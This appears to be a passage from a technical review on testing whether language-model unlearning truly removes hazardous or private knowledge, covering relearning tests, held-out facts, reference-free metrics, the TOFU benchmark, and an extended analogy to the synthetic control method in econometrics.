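Two trials suggest that questions are an imperfect guide to such abilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading language models outperformed novices without access on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models reduced the time and number of attempts people needed for cell culture, but those who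 used the models more did not perform better. One explanation the paper offers is that benchmarks leave out some difficulties of real laboratory work. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Comparing an unlearned model with a reference in this way would take many people. If 10 percent of people using the reference succeed at a task and 20 percent of those using the unlearned model do, an evaluator would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Letting the models attempt the task alone requires no participants, but then small differences in general ability can affect the result as much as forget-domain knowledge does. With small models, the task may also be so hard that both always fail, in which case their scores match but the evaluator learns nothing about removal.

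### Matching outputs without removing the capability

Measuring answers, probabilities or performance on whole tasks compares only what the models produce. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why comparing outputs isn't enough, even though *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls evaluation "trivial" when a retrained model exists because one can measure how the outputs differ.

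In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget domain. The retrained reference had the same design but learned only from the English text. They then trained two more models to imitate the reference's outputs on both languages, one starting from the original bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both imitated it almost perfectly. The researchers then gave the reference and both imitators the same 500 steps of training on Korean. The imitator that began as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two models, which learned at about the same rate.

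The reference had only half as much training as the original model, which would be a flaw in most comparisons. But a repeat of the experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern. In that version, multiplication and division were the forget domain, and extra English text replaced the missing examples. The fresh imitator also rules out the possibility that imitation itself speeds up relearning. The difference came from the starting parameters, which still held something useful for Korean even though it didn't show in the outputs.

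No test that compares only outputs, on text like that used for the imitation, could have caught this. FADE, Cho and colleagues' measure of output distance, would presumably have been close to zero, and so would the probability gap. That gap exposed all of Kaleem's unlearned models because the methods used on them weren't designed to match a reference. Matching outputs may be good enough when outsiders can only send a model prompts, at least for prompts similar to the ones tested, but not when they can train it further, as they can with any downloadable model.

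### Relearning, and the problem of teaching the model

A relearning test gives each model the same amount of further training and compares how much of the capability returns. A common variant measures how much training each model needs to reach a chosen level. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with representation misdirection needed 13 million forget-domain tokens to match an unfiltered model, while a strictly filtered model needed 92 million. The 13 million figure would be hard to interpret alone, but the comparison with the filtered model is strong evidence that representation misdirection had left most of the knowledge in place.

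An obvious objection to testing a model by training it is that the training itself can improve its answers. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on some of the TOFU questions about invented authors. The model was released before anyone had written those questions, so it had never learned the facts, yet its accuracy on the other questions improved substantially. They attribute this to patterns that the questions share. If an unlearned model had made the same gain, an evaluator might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

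An optimised prompt can also supply answers that a model doesn't know. The optimised prompts in one earlier attack were 100 tokens long, and Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of that length can carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the answers the attack got right amount to about 1,430 bits, which shows only that the answers could fit in the prompt. To show that a prompt can carry answers in practice, they optimised one on a model that had memorised the test and then gave it to an ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They suggest that evaluators set and publish a limit on how much information a test may add.

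A retrained reference offers a more direct correction, which is to give it the same training. Let U₀ and U₁ be the unlearned model's scores before and after the extra training, and R₀ and R₁ the reference's:

excess gain = (U₁ − U₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose both models start at 46 on the invented pathogen test, and after the training the reference scores 54 and the unlearned model scores 62. The reference had no hidden knowledge to recover, so its 8-point gain came from what the training taught. The unlearned model gained 16 points, and the extra 8 are evidence that it had kept some hidden knowledge.

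The correction is harder to interpret when the starting scores differ. If the unlearned model that scored 25 rises to 54, its excess gain is 21 points, even though it ends at the same score as the reference. It was suppressing the topic, but its final score is not evidence that it retained more than the reference had. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing gains from different starting accuracies, and compares versions of models that start at nearly the same accuracy. When the starting scores can't be matched, the evaluator should report the final scores alongside the gains.

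Dorna and colleagues instead use a ratio, dividing the reference's gain by the unlearned model's and capping the result at 1. In the first example above, this is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. They applied it to unlearned models that had passed a given metric. For models that passed on word overlap, the result was 0.48, so many models that had seemed to forget relearned considerably faster than the reference. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that handle both images and text.

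Giving both models the same training works only if they would learn equally well from it without hidden knowledge. A badly damaged model may learn slowly, which would mask any knowledge it has kept. The results also depend on training settings, so Lee, Foote and colleagues tried several learning rates on each model and compared the fastest recoveries. With very little training, no model improves, and with enough, every model learns the subject and the scores converge, so scores taken throughout training are more informative than a single score.

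### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a way to avoid the teaching problem without a reference model in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, before evaluators routinely gave a reference the same training as the model being tested. They objected that the time a model takes to relearn means little without a baseline. In their design, the developer makes the model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, where learning one does not reveal another. The evaluator then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the rest. If accuracy on the held-out facts jumps, the model must have had them already.

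They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and calculated

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Every method had a recovery rate above 88 percent for knowledge from the model's original training, such as historical dates and hazardous biology, even though the methods were allowed to reduce accuracy on retained subjects by up to 5 percent. This was some of the clearest evidence at the time that standard unlearning mostly hid knowledge rather than removing it.

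The recovery rate still needs a baseline, because a model that never saw the forget data can also score well. Suppose the original model scores 70 after retraining and the unlearned model scores 62, a recovery rate of 89 percent. If a model that never saw the forget data would score 46, the forget data had added 24 points, and the unlearned model has recovered 16 of them, or 67 percent. The removal still failed, but by less than the first figure suggests. Without the baseline, even a completely successful removal would have a recovery rate of 66 percent and look like a failure.

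The facts also have to be independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for random birthdays by giving the same training to a model that had never learned them. Its best held-out accuracy was 31.2 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Picking the best of many training settings pushes that figure up, so training on some of the birthdays seems to have revealed little or nothing about the others. They could not run this check on historical dates or biology because they had no model that had never learned those facts. Feng and colleagues' result with the invented authors shows that facts can look unrelated without being independent.

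Skills are harder still. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the ability to write code is hard to divide into independent pieces, and the same is probably true of the ability to plan an experiment. For skills, the evaluator needs a reference or a stand-in that gets the same training.

Later work challenged the conclusion more than the design. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the high recovery to the 5 percent damage that Deeb and Roger allowed. In its experiments, forgetting survived further training if it happened before general performance had worsened by 0.1 percent, while later forgetting was usually reversible. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested another method by retraining on two of five forgotten topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5 percent after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000. These results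 are much better than those from 2024, but without a never-taught model for comparison, the 15 percent could be leftover knowledge or something the model learned during retraining.

### A reference is not the upper limit

A model can relearn a capability more slowly than the reference does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models that were much harder to teach than filtered ones, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical 20 percent of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

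They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for models with about one billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed (millions) | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1× |
| Filtering, then representation misdirection | 0.15 | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 | 2.2× |
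| DETER | 2.09 | 20.4× |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion. Some of that advantage may come from medical content that the document filter missed, since removing individual words already doubled the number of retraining tokens required. All the amounts are tiny, with even 2.09 million tokens being only 0.01 percent of what the model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi also trained only one model of each kind at each size. DETER looks less impressive on medical questions, where it and word filtering had converged by the end of the retraining.

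Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model never trained on the documents. The DETER model was trained on medical documents in reverse, and before any retraining it was worse at medical questions than the filtered model. It should fail a test of whether the documents had no influence, because it is too far from the reference. But an evaluator who wants the capability to be hard to restore should prefer it, and needs only a lower limit on the training required to restore the capability.

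### Metrics that need no retrained model

Some metrics are meant to work without a reference. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called DCUE, for developers who fine-tune an openly available model on private data and later have to unlearn part of that data. DCUE compares the unlearned model with the open model from before the fine-tuning, using the probabilities that each assigns to the key words of the correct answers.

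Let S_forget be the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of these probabilities on the forget data. Some of that gap comes from the retain data, which changed the unlearned model but not the open one. To estimate this part, DCUE measures the same gap on validation data that neither model trained on, S_validation, and subtracts it:

corrected gap = S_forget − min(S_validation, S_forget)

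A statistical test then turns the corrected gap into a p-value, and a value near 1 counts as successful unlearning. In simulations with two models, the test's result nearly always agreed with a direct comparison to a retrained reference.

DCUE doesn't need a retrained model because it uses an existing model that never saw the forget data. Such a model exists when the forget data are private documents added in fine-tuning, but not when they are about virology. The method also assumes that fine-tuning on the retain data shifts probabilities equally on the forget and validation data, which is less likely if the forget data are about an unusual subject.

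The score is hard to interpret, partly because the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. Before any unlearning, Phi-1.5 had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁵ when the forget data were 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, and 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ when they were 20 percent. A high value means only that the test found no difference, and a low one, like a high FADE, doesn't show the direction of the difference. Miao and colleagues interpret the near-zero scores of all six methods they tested as incomplete forgetting, but Kaleem's results suggest that excessive suppression could also produce them.

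*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares only the original and unlearned models. It trains probes to recognise the forget data from each model's internal signals, and reports a high risk when both probes confidently agree. This assumes that whatever a probe can recognise is left over from training on the forget data. A model that had never studied virology might still represent virology papers differently from other text because their vocabulary is different. Measuring how much of the signal this explains requires probing a reference model. A low risk score is not conclusive either, since Kaleem's probes found nothing unusual in a model that then relearned the facts faster than the original had.

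## What econometrics requires of a stand-in control

Economists often need to know what would have happened to a country or region without some event, which they can't observe. An evaluator who can't afford a retrained reference has a similar problem. Economists commonly use a synthetic control, a weighted average of places that did not experience the event. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to study how terrorism had affected the economy of the Basque Country, and economists have since learned a good deal about when such an average gives misleading estimates.

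### West Germany without reunification

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, estimated how much the reunification of East and West Germany in October 1990 reduced West Germany's GDP per person up to 2003. Econometricians call West Germany the treated unit and reunification the treatment. The donor pool is the untreated units that may be averaged to form the stand-in control, here 16 other industrialised countries. The pre-period is the time before the treatment, here 1960 to 1990.

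Austria is the single country most like West Germany, but it was poorer and traded more. A mixture of countries can come closer. Each donor country j gets a weight w_j. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. The estimate of West Germany's GDP in year t without reunification is the weighted average of the donors' GDP in that year:

estimate for year t = Σ_j w_j · Y_jt

The estimated effect of reunification is West Germany's actual GDP minus this figure.

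The weights come from the pre-period. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out the rule, which is to choose the weights that minimise

Σ_h v_h · (X_h1 − Σ_j w_j · X_hj)²

Here X_h1 is West Germany's value on predictor h, such as its inflation rate, and X_hj is donor j's value. The constant v_h sets how much a mismatch on that predictor counts. One way to choose these constants is to split the pre-period in two, calculate weights from the earlier part, and keep the constants whose weights best predict GDP in the later part.

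For West Germany, the rule gives Austria a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11, the Netherlands 0.09, and the other 11 countries zero. The table compares this weighted combination with West Germany and with two simpler stand-ins. All the figures in the table are averages over part or all of the 1980s.

| Predictor | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | Average of all 16 donors |
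|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person ($) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 44.4 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.7 |

The last column is the corrected version from *Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025), which also explains that GDP is in current dollars, not in 2002 dollars as the original article stated.

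The synthetic West Germany follows the real one closely from 1960 to 1990, even though the only GDP figure among the predictors is the average for the 1980s. After 1990 the two separate. In an October 2011 draft with a slightly different donor pool, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011) found little effect for the first two years and then a growing gap. By 2003, GDP per person was about 11 percent higher in the synthetic West Germany than in the real one.

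### Why a long match is evidence about hidden causes

Matching six predictors would mean little if West Germany differed from the mixture in something nobody measured, such as how much its economy depended on world demand for machinery. Abadie uses a linear factor model to explain why a long pre-period helps. Without the treatment, the outcome of unit j in year t is

Y_jt = δ_t + θ_t · Z_j + λ_t · μ_j + ε_jt

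The term δ_t affects every unit equally, as a worldwide recession might. Z_j stands for unit j's observed traits and μ_j for its unobserved ones, while θ_t and λ_t represent how much those traits matter in year t, respectively. ε_jt is a random shock to unit j in year t.

Now subtract the synthetic control from the treated unit in a pre-period year. The δ_t terms cancel because the weights add up to one. If the observed traits match, the Z terms cancel too, which leaves

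gap in year t = λ_t · (μ_1 − Σ_j w_j · μ_j) + (ε_1t − Σ_j w_j · ε_jt)

Suppose the mixture depends less on machinery exports than West Germany does. West Germany will pull ahead when world demand for machinery is strong and fall behind when it is weak. The gap can stay near zero only if random shocks offset this hidden difference each time. That could easily happen for one or two years, but it is very unlikely for thirty unless the shocks are large. A close match over many years is therefore evidence that the unobserved traits also match.

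The mathematical limit on the bias follows the same logic. When the synthetic control reproduces the pre-period, the limit shrinks as the number of pre-period years grows, and it rises with the size of the random shocks and the number of unobserved traits. Extra years do not rescue a bad fit. (If λ_t never changes, a hidden difference produces a constant gap that the researcher can simply subtract, which is the idea behind a simpler method called difference-in-differences.)

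### Choosing the donors

A donor that has had the treatment shows some of its effect, so the comparison understates that effect. When Abadie and colleagues studied California's 1988 tobacco control programme, they left out states that had adopted large programmes of their own or raised tobacco taxes substantially. Researchers also drop donors that had a large shock of their own. The 2011 draft on Germany excluded Ireland because of its boom in the 1990s, and Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises.

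Exclusions like these let a researcher influence the result. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that removing countries that did badly in the 1990s could exaggerate the cost of reunification. Ireland, Finland and Sweden got zero weight when the draft's analysis included them, so leaving them out did not change the estimate, which partly answers the objection.

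Each donor should also resemble the treated unit, not just the donors' average. Suppose middle-income countries grow fastest, and a researcher builds a synthetic middle-income country from one very rich country and one very poor one. The average income matches, but the predicted growth is too low because neither donor grows quickly. Abadie calls this interpolation bias. A researcher can reduce it by restricting the pool, as Abadie and colleagues did by using only OECD members, or by adding a penalty to the formula for each donor's distance from the treated unit.

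Spillover occurs when the treatment affects the donors. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands, all neighbours of West Germany, together have 62 percent of the weight. If reunification drew demand and investment away from them and into East Germany, their GDP fell too. The synthetic West Germany's GDP would then be too low, and the estimate would understate the true cost of reunification. Abadie can work out the direction of this bias because only five countries have any weight and everyone can see which they are. Dropping the neighbours would remove the spillover but could worsen the fit, since neighbours tend to face the same regional conditions.

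Having too many donors can lead to overfitting. With three years of data and fifty donors, some mixture will often match the treated unit almost exactly by luck, whatever the unit's hidden traits. The limit on the bias therefore rises with the number of donors. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to narrow the pool. One keeps the donors with the most similar predictors and checks the result on part of the pre-period that was not used to fit the weights. Another groups donors by the shape of their past trajectories and uses only the group nearest the treated unit. The paper's own method estimates the set of donors and their weights together. In simulations, it found the right donors more reliably when the pool contained irrelevant ones, and it performed about as well as existing methods when every donor belonged.

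The treated unit also has to lie within the range of the donors, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest donor or lower than the lowest. West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample, so the synthetic version has 3.5 percent inflation instead of 2.6. A mismatch on one minor predictor may not matter much if the outcome matches. A mismatch on the outcome, GDP per person, matters more. Switzerland had the highest GDP per person for most of the pre-period, so no weighted average of the other countries could reproduce it.

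Ordinary regression gets around this limit by allowing negative weights. According to *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025), a regression on the German data implicitly gives Greece a weight of −0.09, Portugal −0.08, Italy −0.05 and Spain −0.01. It then matches every predictor perfectly, and would do so even if the donors were nothing like West Germany, because it extends straight-line relationships beyond the data. The perfect match therefore hides any differences between the donors and West Germany that a synthetic control would leave visible in the table.

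### Fix the weights first, and stop if the fit is poor

A researcher who already knows the outcomes can try different donors and predictors until one combination gives the answer they want. The weights in a synthetic control depend only on pre-period data, so the researcher can guard against this by calculating and publishing them before looking at any later outcome, or even before the treatment happens.

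If no mixture of donors reproduces the pre-period, Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method. Sometimes the donors can match changes in the outcome but not its level, and the researcher can then work with growth rates. But this can increase the share of random noise in the data. It also fails when the level influences growth, for example if poor countries tend to catch up with rich ones.

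Even when the stand-in control fits well, researchers can't detect an effect no larger than the outcome's usual random variation. For AI models, random variation between replications sets a similar limit.

### A close fit can still mislead

Ferguson and Ross (2021), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, used the tobacco data to build a synthetic Virginia from other states. Virginia had no tobacco programme, so the synthetic version should have kept matching it. It matched Virginia's cigarette sales well in the early years but predicted sales in 2000 poorly. A different mixture of states predicted 2000 exactly and fitted the early years only marginally worse. Nobody could have known from the early data which mixture to trust. The problem was worse for Delaware, where every mixture that predicted 2000 correctly had an unacceptable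 fit in the early years.

Ferguson and Ross suggest measuring the method's error for each donor, then calculating what the treated unit's effect could be if the error there were just as large. Applying this to several well-known studies, including the California one, broadly confirmed their original conclusions.

Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, explains one way a near-perfect fit can fail. In early 2012 the European Union embargoed Iranian oil, and Iranian banks lost access to the SWIFT payment network. Two years later the world price of oil fell by more than half. Spruk built a synthetic Iran from 19 developing countries, and it matched Iran's income before 2012 with a typical error of about 1.4 percent. But oil income averaged 23 percent of Iran's GDP, and the synthetic Iran's share was 15.5 percentage points lower. Oil prices and incomes in most emerging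 economies had risen together before 2012, so heavy dependence on oil looked the same as fast underlying growth until the price collapsed.

The standard method put Iran's loss from sanctions at 12 percent of GDP per person in 2012–15 and about 8 percent after that. Only the first estimate held up under every adjustment for oil, and Spruk concludes that the long-run effect can't be estimated from these donors. Better weights could not have solved the problem, because even the most oil-dependent donor had an oil share of only 17 percent, six points below Iran's. Spruk calls a cause like oil dependence a silent factor, since it is almost invisible before the treatment and active afterwards. The remedy is to measure each unit's exposure to the factor directly instead of relying on the pre-treatment fit.

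### Placebo tests

A placebo test runs the same procedure on a case where the true effect is zero. If the procedure still produces a large estimate, its result for the treated unit is not convincing.

One version, called backdating, moves the treatment to an earlier date. Abadie pretended that reunification had happened in 1980 and built the synthetic West Germany without any later data. The synthetic version still tracked the real West Germany for the next ten years, so the method could predict a decade ahead. A gap opened around 1990, even though the procedure did not use the actual date of reunification.

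Another version moves the treatment to other units. The researcher pretends that each donor country was the one that reunified, builds a synthetic version of it from the remaining countries, and measures the gap after 1990. These gaps show how far countries drift from their synthetic versions for reasons other than reunification. In the 2011 draft, Switzerland, New Zealand and Greece had gaps as large as West Germany's or larger. But their synthetic versions had also fitted badly before 1990 (the best available match for Switzerland was the United States alone), so little could be learned from the later gaps.

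Researchers allow for this by dividing each unit's error after the treatment by its error before:

r_j = R_j(after) ÷ R_j(before)

The error R_j is the square root of the average squared gap between unit j and its synthetic version. A country with an error of $100 before 1990 and $1,500 after it has a ratio of later to earlier error of 15. A country with errors of $1,000 and $2,000 has a larger later error but a ratio of only 2. The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as high as the treated unit's. West Germany had the highest ratio of the 17 countries, so its p-value is 1/17, or about 0.06.

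Leave-one-out checks test whether the result depends on a single donor. Abadie removed each of the five contributing countries in turn and recalculated the weights. The estimated effect was negative every time and stayed close to the original estimate. If removing one country had changed the estimate a lot without changing the pre-period fit, the likely explanation would have been an unusual event in that country.

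### Objections to placebo inference

Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that a placebo test with N units can't give a p-value below 1/N. The German study therefore couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, however much damage reunification had done. If one other country had ranked above West Germany, the p-value would have doubled to 0.12. This limit favours a developer who claims to have removed a capability, because a test with fewer than 20 models can never find a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

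Their remedy leaves out two units at a time, which increases the number of comparisons from about N to about N² and gives a much finer scale of possible p-values. On the California data, with 39 states, the p-value was 0.024, compared with 0.026 from the ordinary test. The benefit is larger in small samples, where the ordinary test cannot detect anything.

The p-value is also hard to interpret unless every unit was equally likely to receive the treatment. West Germany was not picked at random for reunification, and Abadie points out that France, for example, had no country to reunify with. Lei and Sudijono offer a way to measure how much this matters. In the California case, the p-value stays below 0.05 as long as no state's chance of treatment differed from an equal share by more than a factor of about 1.4.

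The choice of donors affects the p-value even when it doesn't affect the estimate. Finland and Sweden had severe crises in the early 1990s, so both would probably have shown large gaps in a placebo test. Leaving them out makes West Germany look more unusual.

Francis raises a further problem with how GDP is adjusted for inflation. He repeated the German analysis with inflation-adjusted GDP, using each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference year for prices. Only 8 of the 44 versions had a p-value below 0.10. If each version had 17 countries, West Germany ranked first in only those eight. Abadie and colleagues, who credit Francis with finding their labelling error, tried two adjustments of their own and describe the results as nearly identical. West Germany still has the highest ratio in their charts, but the ratio is roughly 4 instead of roughly 15. The best-known example of the method is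 therefore less secure than it first appeared, because of a choice most readers would have considered a technicality.

### Checking the method against an experiment

All these checks are indirect, but in 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde published a direct one, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. In the 1970s the American National Supported Work Demonstration had given temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, such as former prisoners and school dropouts. A lottery decided which applicants got a place, so comparing the later earnings of those who did and didn't get one gives a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect. For men, it was a gain of about $900 a year.

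LaLonde then replaced the lottery losers with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have had to do. The participants' yearly earnings seemed to be more than $15,000 below those of one survey group, because the men in that group had held better jobs all along. Choosing more similar men and applying the usual statistical corrections reduced the error, but the answers still varied widely and some had the wrong sign. Even some methods that passed the standard checks of the time gave wrong answers. Without the experiment, a researcher would have had no reliable way to tell which answer was right.

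AI evaluators can use this design more easily than economists can. With a model small enough to retrain, they can train the retrained reference, estimate the baseline from a stand-in as though the reference did not exist, and then compare the estimate with the reference. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* would suit this test. A stand-in that works at a small size may still fail at a large one, but if it fails where the answer is known, evaluators have no reason to trust it elsewhere.

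### From countries to AI models

For a removal claim, the treatment is exposure to the forget data. The original model is the treated unit, and the donors are models that never trained on those data. Suppose three such models score 42, 48 and 53 on the invented pathogen test, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimated baseline is

0.5 × 42 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.2 × 53 = 46

The evaluator then compares the unlearned model's score with the baseline of 46. The weights should make the donors match the original model, not the unlearned one. If unlearning has damaged the model's general abilities, donors chosen to match the damaged model will be weaker, and the baseline will be too low.

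The pre-period is the hardest part of the econometric method to apply to AI models. Developers usually mix the forget data throughout training, so there is no period before the model saw any of it. If a developer added the data late, an earlier checkpoint can provide a true pre-period. Otherwise, the evaluator has to match the models on outcomes that the forget data could not have affected, such as scores on tests of law, history or programming.

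The factor model still applies if t stands for a test instead of a year. Z_j then covers the model's known traits, such as its size and the length of its training. μ_j covers unknown traits, such as how much ordinary biology was in its training data, and λ_t is how much test t depends on those unknown traits. A match across many tests is evidence that the unknown traits match, but only if the tests depend on different traits, because fifty tests of general ability provide little more evidence than one.

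The evaluator also faces a trade-off with no close parallel in the German case. Virology papers don't affect scores on a history test, but those scores reveal almost nothing about a model's knowledge of biology. A cell biology test reveals much more, but virology papers teach some cell biology, so the forget data may have raised the original model's score. Matching on that score would favour donors with too much knowledge of biology. The baseline would then be too high, and an unlearned model that had kept some of the dangerous knowledge could pass.

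If the evaluator uses only the safe tests to choose a comparison model, they can miss a difference in ordinary biology. Two models might have equal scores in law, history and programming even though one was trained on five times as much biology, and the difference would appear only on the pathogen test. Evaluators should therefore compare the amount of ordinary biology in the training data directly, as Spruk does with oil.

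Deciding whether a stand-in meets standards like these takes some judgement, although a fixed checklist seems to help. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues, 2026), three experts answered 16 set questions about synthetic control studies. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they assessed only two such studies. The table restates each standard in this section for AI models.

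| Standard | Failure it prevents | Equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Donors are untreated | Donors share the effect, so it looks too small | No donor trained on the forget data, which rules out most public models |
| Donors are similar | Averaging extremes gives a wrong prediction | Donors have a similar design, size, data mix and later training |
| No spillover | The treatment changes the donors too | No donor trained on text written by a model that had seen the forget data |
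| The pool is small and relevant | A mixture matches by luck | Few donor models, matched on many different tests |
| The treated unit is within the donors' range | The estimate relies on extrapolation | Some donors are at least as capable as the original model on unaffected tests, which is rarely possible at the largest sizes |
| The pre-period fit is long and close | Hidden causes differ | Donors match the original model on many varied tests that the forget data could not affect |
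| Exposure to other causes matches | A silent factor appears later | Donors read a similar amount of ordinary material on neighbouring subjects |
| Weights are fixed before outcomes are seen | Researchers pick the answer they want | The evaluator publishes donors, tests and weights before looking at forget-domain scores |
| A poor fit rules out the method | A biased estimate looks precise | The evaluator reports that no usable baseline exists |
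| The effect is large compared with the noise | Chance looks like an effect | The filtering gap is several times the replication noise |
| Placebo tests across units | The procedure finds effects everywhere | The evaluator runs the procedure on models that never saw the forget data |
| Backdating | The stand-in fits but can't predict | The evaluator leaves some unaffected tests out of the matching and predicts their scores |
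| Leave-one-out checks | One odd donor drives the result | The evaluator drops each donor model in turn |
| Ratio of later to earlier error | Badly fitted units distort the comparison | The evaluator divides the error on forget-domain tests by the error on unaffected tests |
| Comparison with a true experiment | The whole method is wrong and nobody notices | The evaluator checks the stand-in against a retrained reference at an affordable size |

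## Fictional people and invented facts as the baseline

Nearly every public model has been trained on some virology, so an evaluator will struggle to find a donor that wasn't trained on the forget data. Invented facts avoid this problem. If a researcher makes up a novelist, no existing model has been trained on facts about that novelist. The researcher can then train one copy of a model on the invented facts and withhold them from another. The second copy is a true retrained reference and takes little compute to produce.

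### How TOFU works

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this approach common with their benchmark, *TOFU*. They asked GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. When they tried a generic request early on, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "shadows" in the title. A model could guess such facts without learning them. The team therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

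The researchers then fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions and answers. Word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. To make the reference models, they fine-tuned fresh copies of both on the same data, leaving out the 2, 10 or 20 fictional authors to be forgotten. They then made the fully trained models unlearn those authors and compared the results with the reference models.

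The comparison starts with the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 reworded the correct answer and wrote five wrong answers in the same style. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. The truth ratio is

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

The exponent stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. The rewording matters because a model may have memorised the exact words of the original answer. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, so the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model with no basis for choosing between the answers would tend to have ratios near 1. A reference often has some basis, so Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's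 instead of with 1.

They do this with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose 70 percent of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, but only 40 percent of the reference's are. The gap at that value is 0.30. The test finds the largest such gap, D, and the two models differ at the 0.05 level if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

where n and m are the numbers of questions put to each model. With two authors there are 40 questions, and D must exceed 0.30. With 20 authors there are 400, and D only has to exceed 0.10. An unlearned model with a gap of 0.2 would pass the small version and fail the large one. The p-value of this test is the "forget quality" that Cho and colleagues criticised when they proposed FADE.

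None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the two-author version. Some did on the larger versions, but only after the models became nearly useless. A model that produces gibberish can pass the test because it gives right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities. The benchmark therefore also scores how well each model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world. Researchers still use the same references and test, for example in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026).

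### Placebo tests on TOFU

Maini and colleagues also ran the test on pairs of models where they knew the answer. Two references whose training had left out the same authors should look alike, and they did, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The table shows the p-values from comparing other Llama models with the references on the forget authors.

| Model | Reference without 20 authors | Reference without 10 | Reference without 2 |
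|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
| Random parameters | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

Maini and colleagues describe the models in the middle row as indistinguishable from the references, but two of the three p-values are below 0.05. The p-values rise from left to right at least partly because the number of questions falls. Neither model in those comparisons had seen the forget authors. They differ because the reference had been trained on answers about 180 or 190 other invented authors, and so had learned the usual style of a TOFU answer.

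A model that never saw the forget data can therefore still be the wrong comparison if it hasn't learned the retain data. Miao and colleagues' DCUE metric has to correct for this difference.

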